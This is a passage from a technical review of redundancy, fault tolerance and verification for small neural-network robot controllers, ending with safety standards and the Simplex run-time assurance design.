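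Writing down the requirement is a further obstacle. Manganaris and colleagues point out that asking for a system that behaves "as desired" is ambiguous, and that formal methods need an exact statement. In their example, a robot in an office building must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room whenever someone is using it, and visit the break room at least once. This is easy to write in temporal logic if the robot always has correct information about whether the conference room is occupied. A real robot would probably rely on a camera and another network for that information, and if the network fails to detect a person, the robot can enter the room during a meeting while its software still evaluates the formula as satisfied.

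Sampling still works for these robots, but it needs a simulator that can produce realistic kitchens, people and camera images, and a requirement clear enough for software to mark each run as a pass or a failure.

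## Does a robust controller need spare capacity?

The proofs in the previous section assume that every unit in the network works and that the model of the robot is wrong by no more than a stated amount. Spare capacity might help when those assumptions fail. Extra parameters might let the controller respond more smoothly, so that a small sensor error causes only a small change in the command, and extra units might let the network keep working after a few fail.

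### The law of robustness

The best-known argument that smoothness takes extra parameters is a theorem. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with p parameters and n training examples, each with d inputs and a noisy target. They suppose that the network's average squared error is below the noise level, which means that it has memorised some of the noise. Its steepness L, the largest change in output per unit change in input, must then be at least on the order of

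L ≈ √(nd/p)

(This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how much of the noise the network has memorised.) Keeping L at about 1 therefore takes on the order of nd parameters, while fitting the examples without limiting L takes only about n.

Suppose an engineer has 100,000 examples from a quadrotor with 12 state variables. A smooth fit needs on the order of 100,000 × 12, or 1.2 million, parameters. With only 100,000 parameters, L is at least about √12, or 3.5. If the input were a 64-by-64-pixel camera image instead, a smooth fit would need about 410 million parameters, and with 100,000 parameters L would be at least about 64.

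The proof relies on the fact that, for many kinds of data with many inputs, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere. If the targets are +1 or −1 at random, the probability that a given function with steepness L matches all n of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to have a fair chance of matching. Rearranging this gives the law.

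The estimate is also close to the best possible, because a program could store every example's inputs and target and place a smooth bump at each example. This takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 1.3 million for the quadrotor.

### Does the law apply to a small controller?

The law applies only to networks that memorise noise. If the 100,000 targets come from a linear controller with 48 weights, another linear controller with 48 weights can reproduce them all exactly and be no steeper than the original. This is why the theorem needs noise, as Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge. Human demonstrations are noisy, but Bubeck and Sellke point out that an engineer may be able to avoid the problem by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. The evolution strategy used to train the smallest quadrotor controllers gives the network no targets to memorise.

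The data also have to be spread out in a particular way. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a minimum steepness on the order of √(n/p), without the factor d, for arbitrary data within a bounded space. A robot that repeats one gait keeps returning to a narrow loop of states, so its data may be much less varied than the number of inputs suggests.

Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, brings the theorem closer to control by allowing several outputs and examples that depend on the one before, as successive sensor readings do. The theorem still requires noise. Peter also gives explicit constants, without trying to optimise them. For the quadrotor example with 100,000 parameters and normally distributed inputs, they guarantee a minimum steepness of less than 0.004, whereas the rough formula suggests 3.5. The law shows how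 the required size grows with the data, but it doesn't give the number of parameters a particular robot needs.

It is more relevant to controllers that learn from camera images and human demonstrations, where d is large and the targets are noisy. Bubeck and Sellke cite an experiment on handwritten digits in which accuracy on deliberately altered images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters. They estimate that robust recognition of ordinary photographs might take 10 to 100 billion parameters, but call this comparison highly speculative. Size alone may not be enough, since Peter cites a type of model that remains fragile at any size.

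### How many units can fail?

If a robot's network runs on one chip and that chip fails, all the units stop, including the spares. Spare units help against smaller faults, such as a damaged memory cell, and on neuromorphic hardware, where each unit is a separate physical component.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, calculate how many such failures a network can tolerate without retraining. Take a network with one hidden layer, whose units have outputs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest acceptable error in the command, ε′ the error when every unit works, and w the largest weight between a hidden unit and the output. A crashed unit outputs zero, so each crash changes the command by at most w. The network therefore tolerates any N crashes if

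N ≤ (ε − ε′)/w

If a network has 20 units, an acceptable error of 1 newton, a normal error of 0.2 newtons and a w of 0.5, the limit is (1 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.6, so it tolerates one crash. Replacing each unit with ten copies that each have a tenth of the weight lets the network tolerate 16 crashes, but it then has 200 units that can crash. The tolerated share rises from 5% to 8% only because 1.6 no longer has to be rounded down.

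Spare units help more when failures are random. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an output that averages n interchangeable units. If each unit has a 1% chance of crashing, the output falls by 1% on average, whatever n is, but its standard deviation is about 3% with 10 units and 0.3% with 1,000. Extra units make the damage more predictable without reducing its average. The general version of this result assumes layers of at least about 100 units in which neighbouring units do similar things, so it doesn't cover an 8×8 controller.

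A crash in an early layer can do more harm because later layers pass the error on. In a 32×32 network of tanh units with no weight above 0.1, losing a unit in the second hidden layer changes the output by at most 0.1. Losing one in the first can change it by up to 0.32, since all 32 units in the second layer receive the error. A faulty unit can do even more harm if it sends a wrong value instead of zero. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that no network tolerates even one such unit if there is no limit on the value it can send.

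How evenly a network's units share the work depends on training and isn't determined by the network's size. Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, compared two networks, each with two hidden layers of ten units. They trained one with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any single unit.

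| Units disabled | Increase in error, with dropout | Increase in error, without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 18% | 144% |
| 5 of 20 | 49% | 437% |

Dropout raised the intact network's error by about 11%. The task was to predict a number from synthetic data, not to control a robot, and Senysh and Bychkov's conclusions understate the damage shown in their results. The comparison still suggests that a network with spare units can be fragile if it wasn't trained to work with some of them missing.

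### Duplicating one unit

The balancing robot in the previous section shows what a spare copy does in a closed loop. Its lean x changes at the rate x + u, and two ReLU units can produce its capped command of −2x:

u = 10 − ReLU(2x + 10) + ReLU(2x − 10)

Replacing the first unit with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, leaves the command unchanged at every lean. Both copies receive the same input, so they turn on and off together. A verifier that uses this fact can merge them and has no new case to split. Otherwise, it may consider four on/off combinations when the copies are unstable, although only two can occur.

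If the original unit crashes when the robot is upright, the command jumps from 0 to 10 degrees per second. If one of the two copies crashes instead, the command jumps only to 5, but the robot still falls. At a lean of x degrees, up to 5 either way, the command is now 5 − x and gravity adds x, so the robot tips to the right at a steady 5 degrees per second.

More copies reduce the effect of losing one:

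| Copies of the first unit | After losing one copy, the robot settles at | It recovers from leans to the right below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | It falls | None |
| 5 | 3.3 degrees | 5.7 degrees |
| 12 | 1.0 degree | 7.9 degrees |
| 102 | 0.1 degrees | 9.7 degrees |

A different arrangement needs far fewer copies. If the motor enforces its own limit, the network can instead compute

u = −2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x)

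With three copies of each unit, losing one that responds to leans to the right leaves a command of −(4/3)x on that side. This is still stronger than gravity, so the robot comes fully upright from any lean below 10 degrees. Six units in this arrangement tolerate the crash of one unit better than the original network does with 102 copies of its first unit. This is because all six units are off when the robot is upright, whereas the original network produces a zero command by cancelling two large numbers.

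### What proving fault tolerance adds

A proof about the intact network doesn't cover the network after a unit crashes, because the damaged network computes a different function. If an engineer duplicates all 64 units of a 32×32 network, any of the 128 units could crash. The two copies of each unit are interchangeable, so proving that the network tolerates any one crash takes 65 proofs, one for the intact network and one for each original unit at half strength. Proving that it tolerates any two crashes takes 2,145.

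A single proof can sometimes replace all the separate ones. The engineer lets the strength of every unit vary between its value with one copy lost and its full value, and has the verifier check the whole range. For the six-unit balancing controller, the lean then shrinks at a rate between x/3 and x while the motor is within its limit, so the proof covers every combination of faults that leaves at least two copies of each unit. In a larger network, this proof may fail even when the separate proofs would succeed, because it must cover cases in which every unit is damaged at once.

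Lynch (2024), in *Abstraction in Neural Networks*, offers another way to avoid checking each fault, for networks whose units either fire or don't. Lynch replaces each unit with m copies, divides the weights by m, and slightly lowers the threshold at which units fire. The large network can then be compared with two small networks that have no failures, one with the original thresholds and one with the lowered thresholds. As long as failures in the large network stay within set limits, a unit that fires in the first small network has all its surviving copies fire in the large one, and a unit that stays silent in the second has all its copies stay silent. An engineer could therefore prove properties of the two small networks and apply the results to the large, redundant one. Lynch expects similar results for units with continuous outputs, which most robot controllers use, but proves them only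 for units that either fire or don't.

### Using less information

Simplifying a controller may also make it more robust, because errors in the inputs it ignores can't change what it does. If a controller uses only one in every thousand bits from its sensors, corrupting one bit at random is unlikely to affect it.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, train controllers this way by charging for information. An encoder turns each sensor reading into a short internal description, and a model predicts the next description from the current one and the command. The robot earns its normal reward minus a charge for each bit that the model failed to predict. For example, if the model gave the new description a probability of one half, the charge is for one bit, and if it gave it one sixteenth, the charge is for four. (This assumes that the encoder always gives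 the same description for the same reading.)

Penalizing the number of bits a controller uses changes what the robot does as well as what it senses. In the paper's driving example, overtaking and tailgating require close attention to other cars, so a controller limited to few bits stays in its lane and leaves a larger gap. This widens the safety margin but makes the journey slower. The controller can also use its own predictions to continue for a while if a sensor briefly cuts out.

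Eysenbach and colleagues report that their controllers were more robust than those from other methods and earned up to five times the reward of a standard way of limiting information. But limiting information doesn't necessarily make the network smaller. The encoder, the model and the part that chooses commands are all neural networks, and an auditor would have to examine each one. A controller that depends on a few bits is also vulnerable if the sensor that supplies them fails. The random-corruption argument doesn't cover that case, and a second sensor would help only if the controller had learned to use it.

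### A tighter guarantee for simpler policies

Simplicity can also strengthen a guarantee of how well a controller will work in places the robot has never seen. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) train controllers in a set of example environments and calculate a limit on how poorly they will perform on average in new ones. The limit holds with high probability and applies to controllers that involve some randomness, such as a network with weights drawn from a distribution. They demonstrate the approach on simulated grasping and on a small drone that flies between obstacles.

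For costs between 0 and 1, a common form of the PAC-Bayes bound is

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √[(K + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)]

N is the number of training environments and 1 − δ is the confidence. K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained distribution over controllers has moved from one that the engineer fixed before training. Suppose N is 1,000, δ is 1% and the average cost in training is 0.05. The limit on the average cost in new environments is then about 0.15 if K is 10 and about 0.37 if K is 200.

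A policy is simple in this sense if it has learned little beyond its starting point. A large network can have a low K if training changes its weights only slightly, because K doesn't count parameters. Spare capacity doesn't necessarily weaken the guarantee, but it can if training uses it to store details of the examples. The guarantee also requires the new environments to come from the same source as the training ones. If no training environment involved a broken propeller, a low K is no evidence that the drone can fly with one.

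### Does pruning make a controller more robust?

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, claim that removing weights never makes a controller less robust to altered sensor readings. They measure the size of the weights in each layer and multiply the results to get an upper limit on how sharply the network's output can change with its input. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these measures, so it can't raise the limit.

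But the true steepness can rise while the limit falls. Consider this network:

F = 3 ReLU(u) − 2 ReLU(u)

For positive u, F equals u, so its steepness is 1, while the formula gives an upper limit of about 5.1. Pruning the second unit lowers the limit to 3, but F becomes 3u, so the controller reacts three times as strongly to a sensor error. The theorem therefore shows that pruning can't worsen a particular guarantee, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title.

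Their experiments are more useful evidence. They pruned networks during training on three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah), then attacked them by altering their sensor readings to reduce the reward. Moderate pruning gave up to 25% higher certified robustness while preserving at least 95% of normal performance. Their analysis suggests that moderate pruning works best because removing more weights improves the guarantee but eventually damages the behaviour. The attacks didn't include pushes or broken legs, and a controller that reacts less to its sensors may respond too weakly to a real push.

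The size comparisons in earlier sections don't settle this question, because something besides size could explain each result. A better test would train one design at several sizes, giving each enough compute to train, then measure how often each version keeps working despite noise, pushes and a disabled joint. It would also need to prune some of the large versions to separate the capacity that helps training from the capacity that helps on the robot.

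### Large in training, small on the robot

Some capacity is useful only during training, such as the critic and the large teachers used to train the 2,084-parameter quadrotor controller. Langer and Ay's simulated robots also seemed to need more information flow while learning than afterwards.

*Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) counts the parameters needed to run the controller separately from those needed to continue training it. The method prunes the large network as it learns. In the cheetah and hopper simulations, both counts fell to less than half those of the baseline method. One variant with a weaker penalty on size scored higher than the baseline but kept larger networks.

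Bubeck and Sellke warn that their law still applies to distilled networks. If a small network fits the noisy examples below the noise level, having a large teacher barely lowers the minimum steepness. The quadrotor controller avoids the problem because it copied its teachers' commands, which can be smooth even if the teachers learned from noisy experience. Peter also notes an extension of the law to pruned networks. In this extension, the choice of which connections to keep counts towards the network's effective size, because that choice can store information about the examples.

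Removing the extra capacity after training also removes the controller's ability to learn from new conditions. That may be acceptable for a robot that does one job in one place, but a robot that has to cope with new ground or a damaged leg needs some way to adapt while running.

### Adapting with memory

One remembered number can correct an error that extra units alone can't remove. The steady wind in the previous section, which adds 1 degree per second to the balancing robot's rate of tipping, leaves the robot leaning by 1 degree. Copies of its units don't change this, because they produce the same command. Now let the controller keep a running total z of its past leans, where z changes at the rate x, and give the command

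u = −2x − z/4

The total keeps growing until the robot is upright, which happens when z is 4 and the extra term exactly cancels the wind. The controller has in effect estimated the wind without a sensor. It can correct some internal faults in the same way. In the 12-copy example, losing a copy made the robot settle at 1 degree, and the running total would bring it back upright.

Memory can also cause errors. When the wind stops, z is still 4, so the controller keeps pushing as if the wind were blowing. Two seconds later, the robot leans about 0.7 degrees the other way before it recovers. Giving the total more weight makes the controller adapt faster, but too much weight makes the robot swing back and forth.

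The quadrotor controller from Eschmann and colleagues adapts in a similar way, using its 16 remembered numbers. Its weights stay fixed in flight, so a verifier can still analyse the controller as one function, but the memory could make the proof take much more computation. If each remembered number counted as one more state, the number of matrix checks for each part of the ten-state quadrotor's region would rise from 1,024 to about 67 million.

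Other controllers change their weights as they run. Mallik and Ching (2025), in *Episodically adapted network-based controllers*, spread control over more units than the robot has directions of movement, so that many patterns of activity produce the same push. At the end of each trial, the computer uses the recorded states and costs, without a model of the robot, to estimate how good different commands would have been, then updates the connections between units. They tested the method in simulation on a sliding mass and a pendulum on a cart. When they removed some units before, during or after learning, the network adjusted and could still do the task.

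This is a clearer use of spare capacity than duplication, because the remaining units learn to take over. But extra units make learning harder. For a cart-pole with two directions of movement, the method estimates 576 numbers with 10 units and 10,816 with 50, so it needs much more data from each trial.

Mallik and Ching analyse when the learning converges for robots whose motion follows linear equations. A proof about a controller doesn't cover it after an update changes its weights. The engineer has to prove that every update the method could make is safe, verify the new weights before the robot uses them, or rely on something outside the network to stop a bad command.

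## What do duplicate parts and controllers add to safety, and to the proof?

Spare units inside a network can't help when the chip that runs it fails or its only sensor breaks. So engineers also duplicate sensors, motors and whole controllers. The safety this adds depends mainly on how often the duplicates fail together.

### When one failure in ten has a shared cause

Suppose a robot arm has to stop whenever a person steps within reach. A channel, consisting of a sensor, a processor and a switch that cuts power to the motors, fails to stop the arm on one occasion in 1,000. A second channel with the same failure rate can stop the arm by itself. If the two fail independently, both fail on one occasion in a million.

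Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as dust on both lenses. With p for one channel's failure probability and β for the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is

P = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001, so the arm fails to stop about once in 10,000 occasions. The second channel makes this failure ten times less likely, rather than the thousand times calculated by assuming independent failures.

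| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When 10% of failures are shared, a third channel adds almost no safety, but reducing the shared fraction to 1% makes two channels about nine times safer. One way to reduce it is to follow Pfeifer's principle that redundant parts should rely on different physical processes. For example, dust that blocks two cameras leaves a pressure-sensitive floor mat working. The bottom row describes two computers that run the same network, if all the failures come from the network.

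Two channels also cause nearly twice as many false alarms as one, because either can stop the arm needlessly. That is usually acceptable for an arm, but a quadrotor can't stop its motors in mid-air. It might instead have three channels and follow the majority, which is wrong only if at least two channels are wrong. If each channel fails independently with probability p, the probability of a wrong majority is 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million when p is 0.001. The voter that compares the channels can also fail. If it does so once in 100,000 occasions, the total rises to about 13 in a million, mostly because of the voter.

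### Twenty-seven programs

Parts that wear out often fail at unrelated times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this isn't automatically true of design faults in software. The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities worked separately from one specification to write programs for the part of an anti-missile system that decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and all 27 then ran on the same million random cases.

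Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, while the paper's statistics imply about 126 if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which an earlier project had debugged. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people make the same mistakes there, or that testing removes the unshared faults first. If testing has that effect, a second version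 helps least against the faults that survive a robot's acceptance tests.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against an expected 115. The most common fault was again geometric. Many programs drew a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Using different languages gave little protection. In 146 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed in exactly the same cases.

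Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. Much of that improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 failed about 173 times on average. The worst group of three failed 419 times, so voting was better at removing one program's unusual mistakes than mistakes that many programs shared.

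Both experiments could count joint failures because the programs failed often enough. A safety system might have to fail less than once in many millions of hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at that level, yet an engineer who multiplies two tiny failure probabilities together makes that assumption.

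### Do separately trained networks fail together?

Two networks that start from different random weights may end up with different values for every parameter, but they usually share a simulator, a reward and a set of training cases. If the simulator has the wrong mass for a quadrotor, both networks learn to fly a quadrotor with that mass instead of the real one.

Most measurements of shared errors come from networks that classify images or answer questions, so they are only indirect evidence about robot controllers. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that errors were positively correlated in every pair of models it compared, and strongly correlated between its two neural networks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models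 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors also become more alike as models become more capable. Better controllers might therefore be less useful as backups for one another, though nobody has shown this for small ones.

Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a vote can't identify which one. Voting helped in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), which is closer to robotics. A combination of different networks recognised traffic signs more robustly than single networks did, particularly when more reliable and confident networks had more weight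 in the vote.

A controller's command is usually a number, so a group of controllers can average their commands instead of voting. If each of n controllers makes errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the typical error of the average is

σ √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If five controllers each have a typical error of 1 newton, the average of their outputs has a typical error of 0.45 newtons when the correlation ρ between their errors is zero, and 0.77 newtons when ρ is 0.5. With ρ at 0.5, even a thousand controllers would leave an error of 0.71 newtons.

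### Choosing networks by proof

Verification tools can look for shared errors directly. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with a hidden layer of 30 units. All were between 96.3% and 96.6% accurate, so their accuracy gave little reason to prefer one over another. The procedure for choosing five of them was as follows:

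1. Find 200 images that all ten networks classify correctly.
2. Join two networks side by side so that they receive the same image, and ask the verifier for a small change to the image that makes both wrong.
3. Repeat this for every pair in a group of five, for every image and for six sizes of change, which makes 12,000 questions.
4. Give each network a uniqueness score, which is 1 minus the average share of questions on which it and another member have a joint error.
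5. Replace the member with the lowest score with a network from outside the group that scores higher, and repeat.

In the first group, the two weakest members scored about 88% when each pixel was changed by 0.02 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1). The researchers replaced each of them with a network that had scored 99% in the other group. In both cases, the new group resisted altered images considerably better on 200 fresh examples, and its ordinary accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

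The method works with pairs because larger groups take too long to verify. Checking one pair usually took seconds, and about 1% of these checks timed out. When the researchers checked all five networks at once, 35% of the checks were unresolved after 24 hours, even though the five networks have only 150 hidden units in total. Tools have improved since 2022, but each added network still multiplies the number of on/off cases of hidden units.

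Proofs about pairs of networks are sometimes enough to verify the whole group. If no two of the five networks can be wrong about the same altered image, at most one is wrong at a time and a majority vote is always right. Ten small proofs, one for each pair, would then replace one large one. However, across all the pairs and two sets of images, the verifier found a joint error in 49,978 of 108,000 checks, so the condition often fails. The groups that Amir and colleagues tested also average their members' outputs instead of taking a vote, so a single confidently wrong network can make the group wrong.

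A quick search for altered images found only 27,703 of the joint errors, so an engineer who relied on it would have overestimated how different the networks were. The researchers were extending the method to controllers, where two networks might both be wrong without causing danger, or might each make small errors that accumulate over many cycles.

### Combining controllers without a new proof

How much of the proofs about individual controllers still holds when they are combined depends on the rule that combines them. If proofs show that no controller ever commands more than 10 newtons, the average of their commands can't exceed 10 newtons either. But if one controller steers safely to the left of an obstacle and another steers safely to the right, averaging their commands can drive the robot straight into it.

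A shared certificate prevents this kind of problem. For the balancing robot from earlier sections, whose lean x changes at the rate x + u, the certificate V = x² changes at the rate

2x(x + u)

The command u appears only once, multiplied by a number that is the same for every controller. If two commands both make V fall, then any average of them does too, as does switching between them from one moment to the next. The argument also applies to other robots whose commands enter the equations of motion as a force or torque, as in the cart-pole. The engineer then proves one condition for each controller and needs no proof about the combination. But all the controllers must satisfy the same V, which rules out some of the diversity that made them worth combining. In the obstacle example, no single certificate could hold for both turns and fail for the collision.

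Sensors can be combined even more simply. Suppose the balancing robot has three lean sensors, each accurate to half a degree when it works, and the controller uses the middle reading. If one sensor fails, its reading is above both good readings, below both or between them. In each case the middle reading lies within the range of the good ones, so it is still accurate to half a degree. The proof about the controller then only has to cover an error of half a degree, whatever the broken sensor does. The robot recovers from any lean below 10 degrees and settles within 1 degree of upright.

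Averaging the three readings wouldn't work. If one sensor sticks at 30 degrees while the robot is upright, the average is 10 degrees. The controller pushes left as hard as it can, and the robot falls.

The middle-reading rule takes three ReLU units to build, so a verifier could analyse it together with the network. The rule does not protect against two sensors failing together or a bent bracket that tilts all three.

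### A second motor

A spare motor can enlarge the verified operating region. The balancing robot's motor can counter gravity up to a lean of 10 degrees. The table gives the leans from which the robot recovers with two or three such motors, assuming each follows the same rule as before and adds no weight. For a stuck motor, the leans given are in the direction that motor pushes.

| Motors | All working | One dead | One stuck at full power |
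|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10 degrees | It falls | It falls |
| 2 | Below 20 degrees | Below 10 degrees | It falls |
| 3 | Below 30 degrees | Below 20 degrees | Below 10 degrees, but it settles at 3.3 |

A system with two motors needs a switch to disconnect a motor that gets stuck, but the switch may fail to open or may disconnect a healthy motor. Adding a third motor removes the need for a switch because the two working motors can overpower the stuck one.

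The proof is easy in the two-motor case. Near upright, the lean x shrinks at the rate 3x with both motors and x with one, so V = x² falls either way. Because V is a certificate for both conditions, the guarantee still holds if a motor fails at any moment while the robot leans less than 10 degrees.

A robot with two working motors can recover from a 15-degree lean, but if one motor fails before the robot has recovered, the other is too weak to overcome gravity and the robot falls. Separate proofs for the healthy and the damaged robot would both be correct but wouldn't cover this fall. The operator can either let the robot lean up to 20 degrees in normal operation or limit it to 10 so that it can recover after a motor failure. If the designer had replaced one large motor with two half-sized ones, rather than adding a second large one, the healthy robot would recover from 10 degrees and the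 damaged one from only 5.

### Seventy-nine versions of one robot

A four-legged robot commonly has 12 joints. With up to two failed joints, there are 79 cases: one with no failures, 12 with one and 66 with two. Each case has its own equations of motion. If a joint can fail in two ways, by going limp or by jamming, there are 289 cases.

One part of the proof for the four-joint factory arm described earlier took 9.5 hours. Repeating that part for 79 cases would take a month. Each proof would also be much harder, because a 12-joint robot has at least 24 states and the arm has eight. If the left and right sides of the robot and its controller are exact mirror images, each pair of mirrored cases needs only one proof, which leaves 43 cases.

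Sampling is more practical. To show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1% in all 79 cases at once, an engineer needs 893 failure-free runs of each case. That makes 70,547 runs, or about eight days of simulated time if each lasts ten seconds. Letting joints fail at their natural rate in the simulator would not replace these tests. If a joint fails in one run out of 1,000, there is a 63% chance that 459 runs include no joint failure.

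The number of proofs also depends on how the robot responds to damage. One controller that works in all 79 cases needs 79 proofs. A robot with a special controller for each case also needs a detector to recognise the fault and select the matching controller. If the detector could mistake any case for any other, there are 6,162 wrong combinations of damage and controller, and some may be dangerous even for a moment.

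### Robots that keep going

Physical robots have recovered from damage that their designers didn't plan for individually. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) used a simulator to build a map of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot and predict how well each would work. After damage, the robot tries the gait predicted to work best and measures how well it walks. A program then adjusts the predictions for similar gaits, and the robot tries again. The robot found a gait that worked in less than two minutes after each of five kinds of damage, including broken and missing legs. The same method let a robotic arm recover from 14 kinds of joint damage.

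A robot that responds to damage by trying stored gaits needs no fault detector, because it only has to measure how well each gait works. However, it needs spare legs, and storing many gaits makes its controller larger. A proof in advance would have to cover about 2.2 million combinations, because six legs with three joints each give 172 cases of up to two failed joints, and each case must be paired with 13,000 gaits. The damaged robot also discovers bad gaits by trying some of them, which is more acceptable for a small robot on a laboratory floor than for a heavy one beside people.

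A robot can also survive a failure by doing less. *Stability and control of a quadrocopter despite the complete loss of one, two, or three propellers* (Mueller and D'Andrea, 2014) shows that a damaged quadrocopter can still hold its position if it gives up control of its heading and spins continuously. It doesn't need a spare propeller, but the remaining propellers need spare thrust. Each propeller carries a quarter of the weight in normal hovering, and if two opposite ones fail, each of the others has to carry at least half. If the motors already run near their limit in normal flight, no controller can make this work.

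### What the rules require

ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines five categories of design.

| Category | Effect of faults on the safety function |
|---|---|
| B and 1 | One fault can disable it, though category 1 uses well-tried parts to make this less likely |
| 2 | One fault can disable it, but regular automatic checks detect the loss |
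| 3 | No single fault disables it, but several undetected faults may |
| 4 | Even a build-up of undetected faults doesn't disable it |

Designs in categories 3 and 4 usually have two channels. They must also score at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist of measures against common-cause failures, such as diversity and physical separation. Each safety function also has a performance level from a to e, based mainly on how often it fails dangerously. Level d requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

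The older standards for industrial robots required level d and category 3 for safety-related controls. According to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 largely replaces this blanket rule with a default level for each safety function, such as c for an emergency stop and d for limiting the robot to a reduced speed. A designer can choose a different level after a more detailed risk assessment. Level b is usually enough for a separate class of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard.

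KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview from an automation company, says that category 3 is no longer mandatory if the rate of dangerous failures is low enough. It also asks whether future robots will have single-channel safety systems. The standard has therefore moved slightly from requiring duplicate parts towards requiring a low rate of dangerous failures.

That result would be hard to demonstrate for a learned controller. Manufacturers can estimate how often a relay fails from records of many relays, but a network gives the same wrong command whenever it receives the same input. Showing with 99% confidence, by tests alone, that the network fails dangerously less than once in a million hours would take 4.6 million hours without such a failure, or about 525 years on one robot. This favours leaving the safety function to a simple monitor and back-up outside the learned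 controller.

According to a European Parliament summary, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, guidance from Germany's accident insurers, there is no transitional period in which manufacturers can choose between the two. The 2025 robot standards became harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so products that follow them are presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. IBF Solutions describes this status only under the old Directive.

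It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights no longer change. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because the network evolved during training and remains unpredictable afterwards. This interpretation has no legal force, but under it most learned safety components would need the outside assessment, and a frozen network with 19 parameters would not be exempt for being small.

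The requirements for AI in machines are also still changing. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that monitors workplace risks, explains that the technical duties for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act will no longer apply directly to machines. The European Commission must instead write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These must reflect, among other things, risk management, data governance, technical documentation and the reporting of serious incidents, according to a note by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). Until AI standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can use those adopted under the AI Act to show that they meet the relevant safety requirements.

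## Can a small verified controller guard a large unverified one?

A robot may not need a proof about its main controller if a simpler one can always take over before harm occurs. For example, a warehouse robot might steer with a network of billions of parameters while a few lines of code compare its speed with the distance to the nearest obstacle and brake if the obstacle is too close for that speed. Engineers call this run-time assurance. The proof then covers the few lines of code and the braking, whatever the network's size.

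### Using simplicity to control complexity

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) proposed pairing a complex program with a simple one, and questioned the common belief that combining different versions of a program makes software more robust.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. Suppose a slow sorting program has been proved correct and a fast one hasn't. The computer runs the fast program first but lets it only rearrange the items, not change, add or delete any. A short check then tests in one pass whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct,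 however bad the fast program is.

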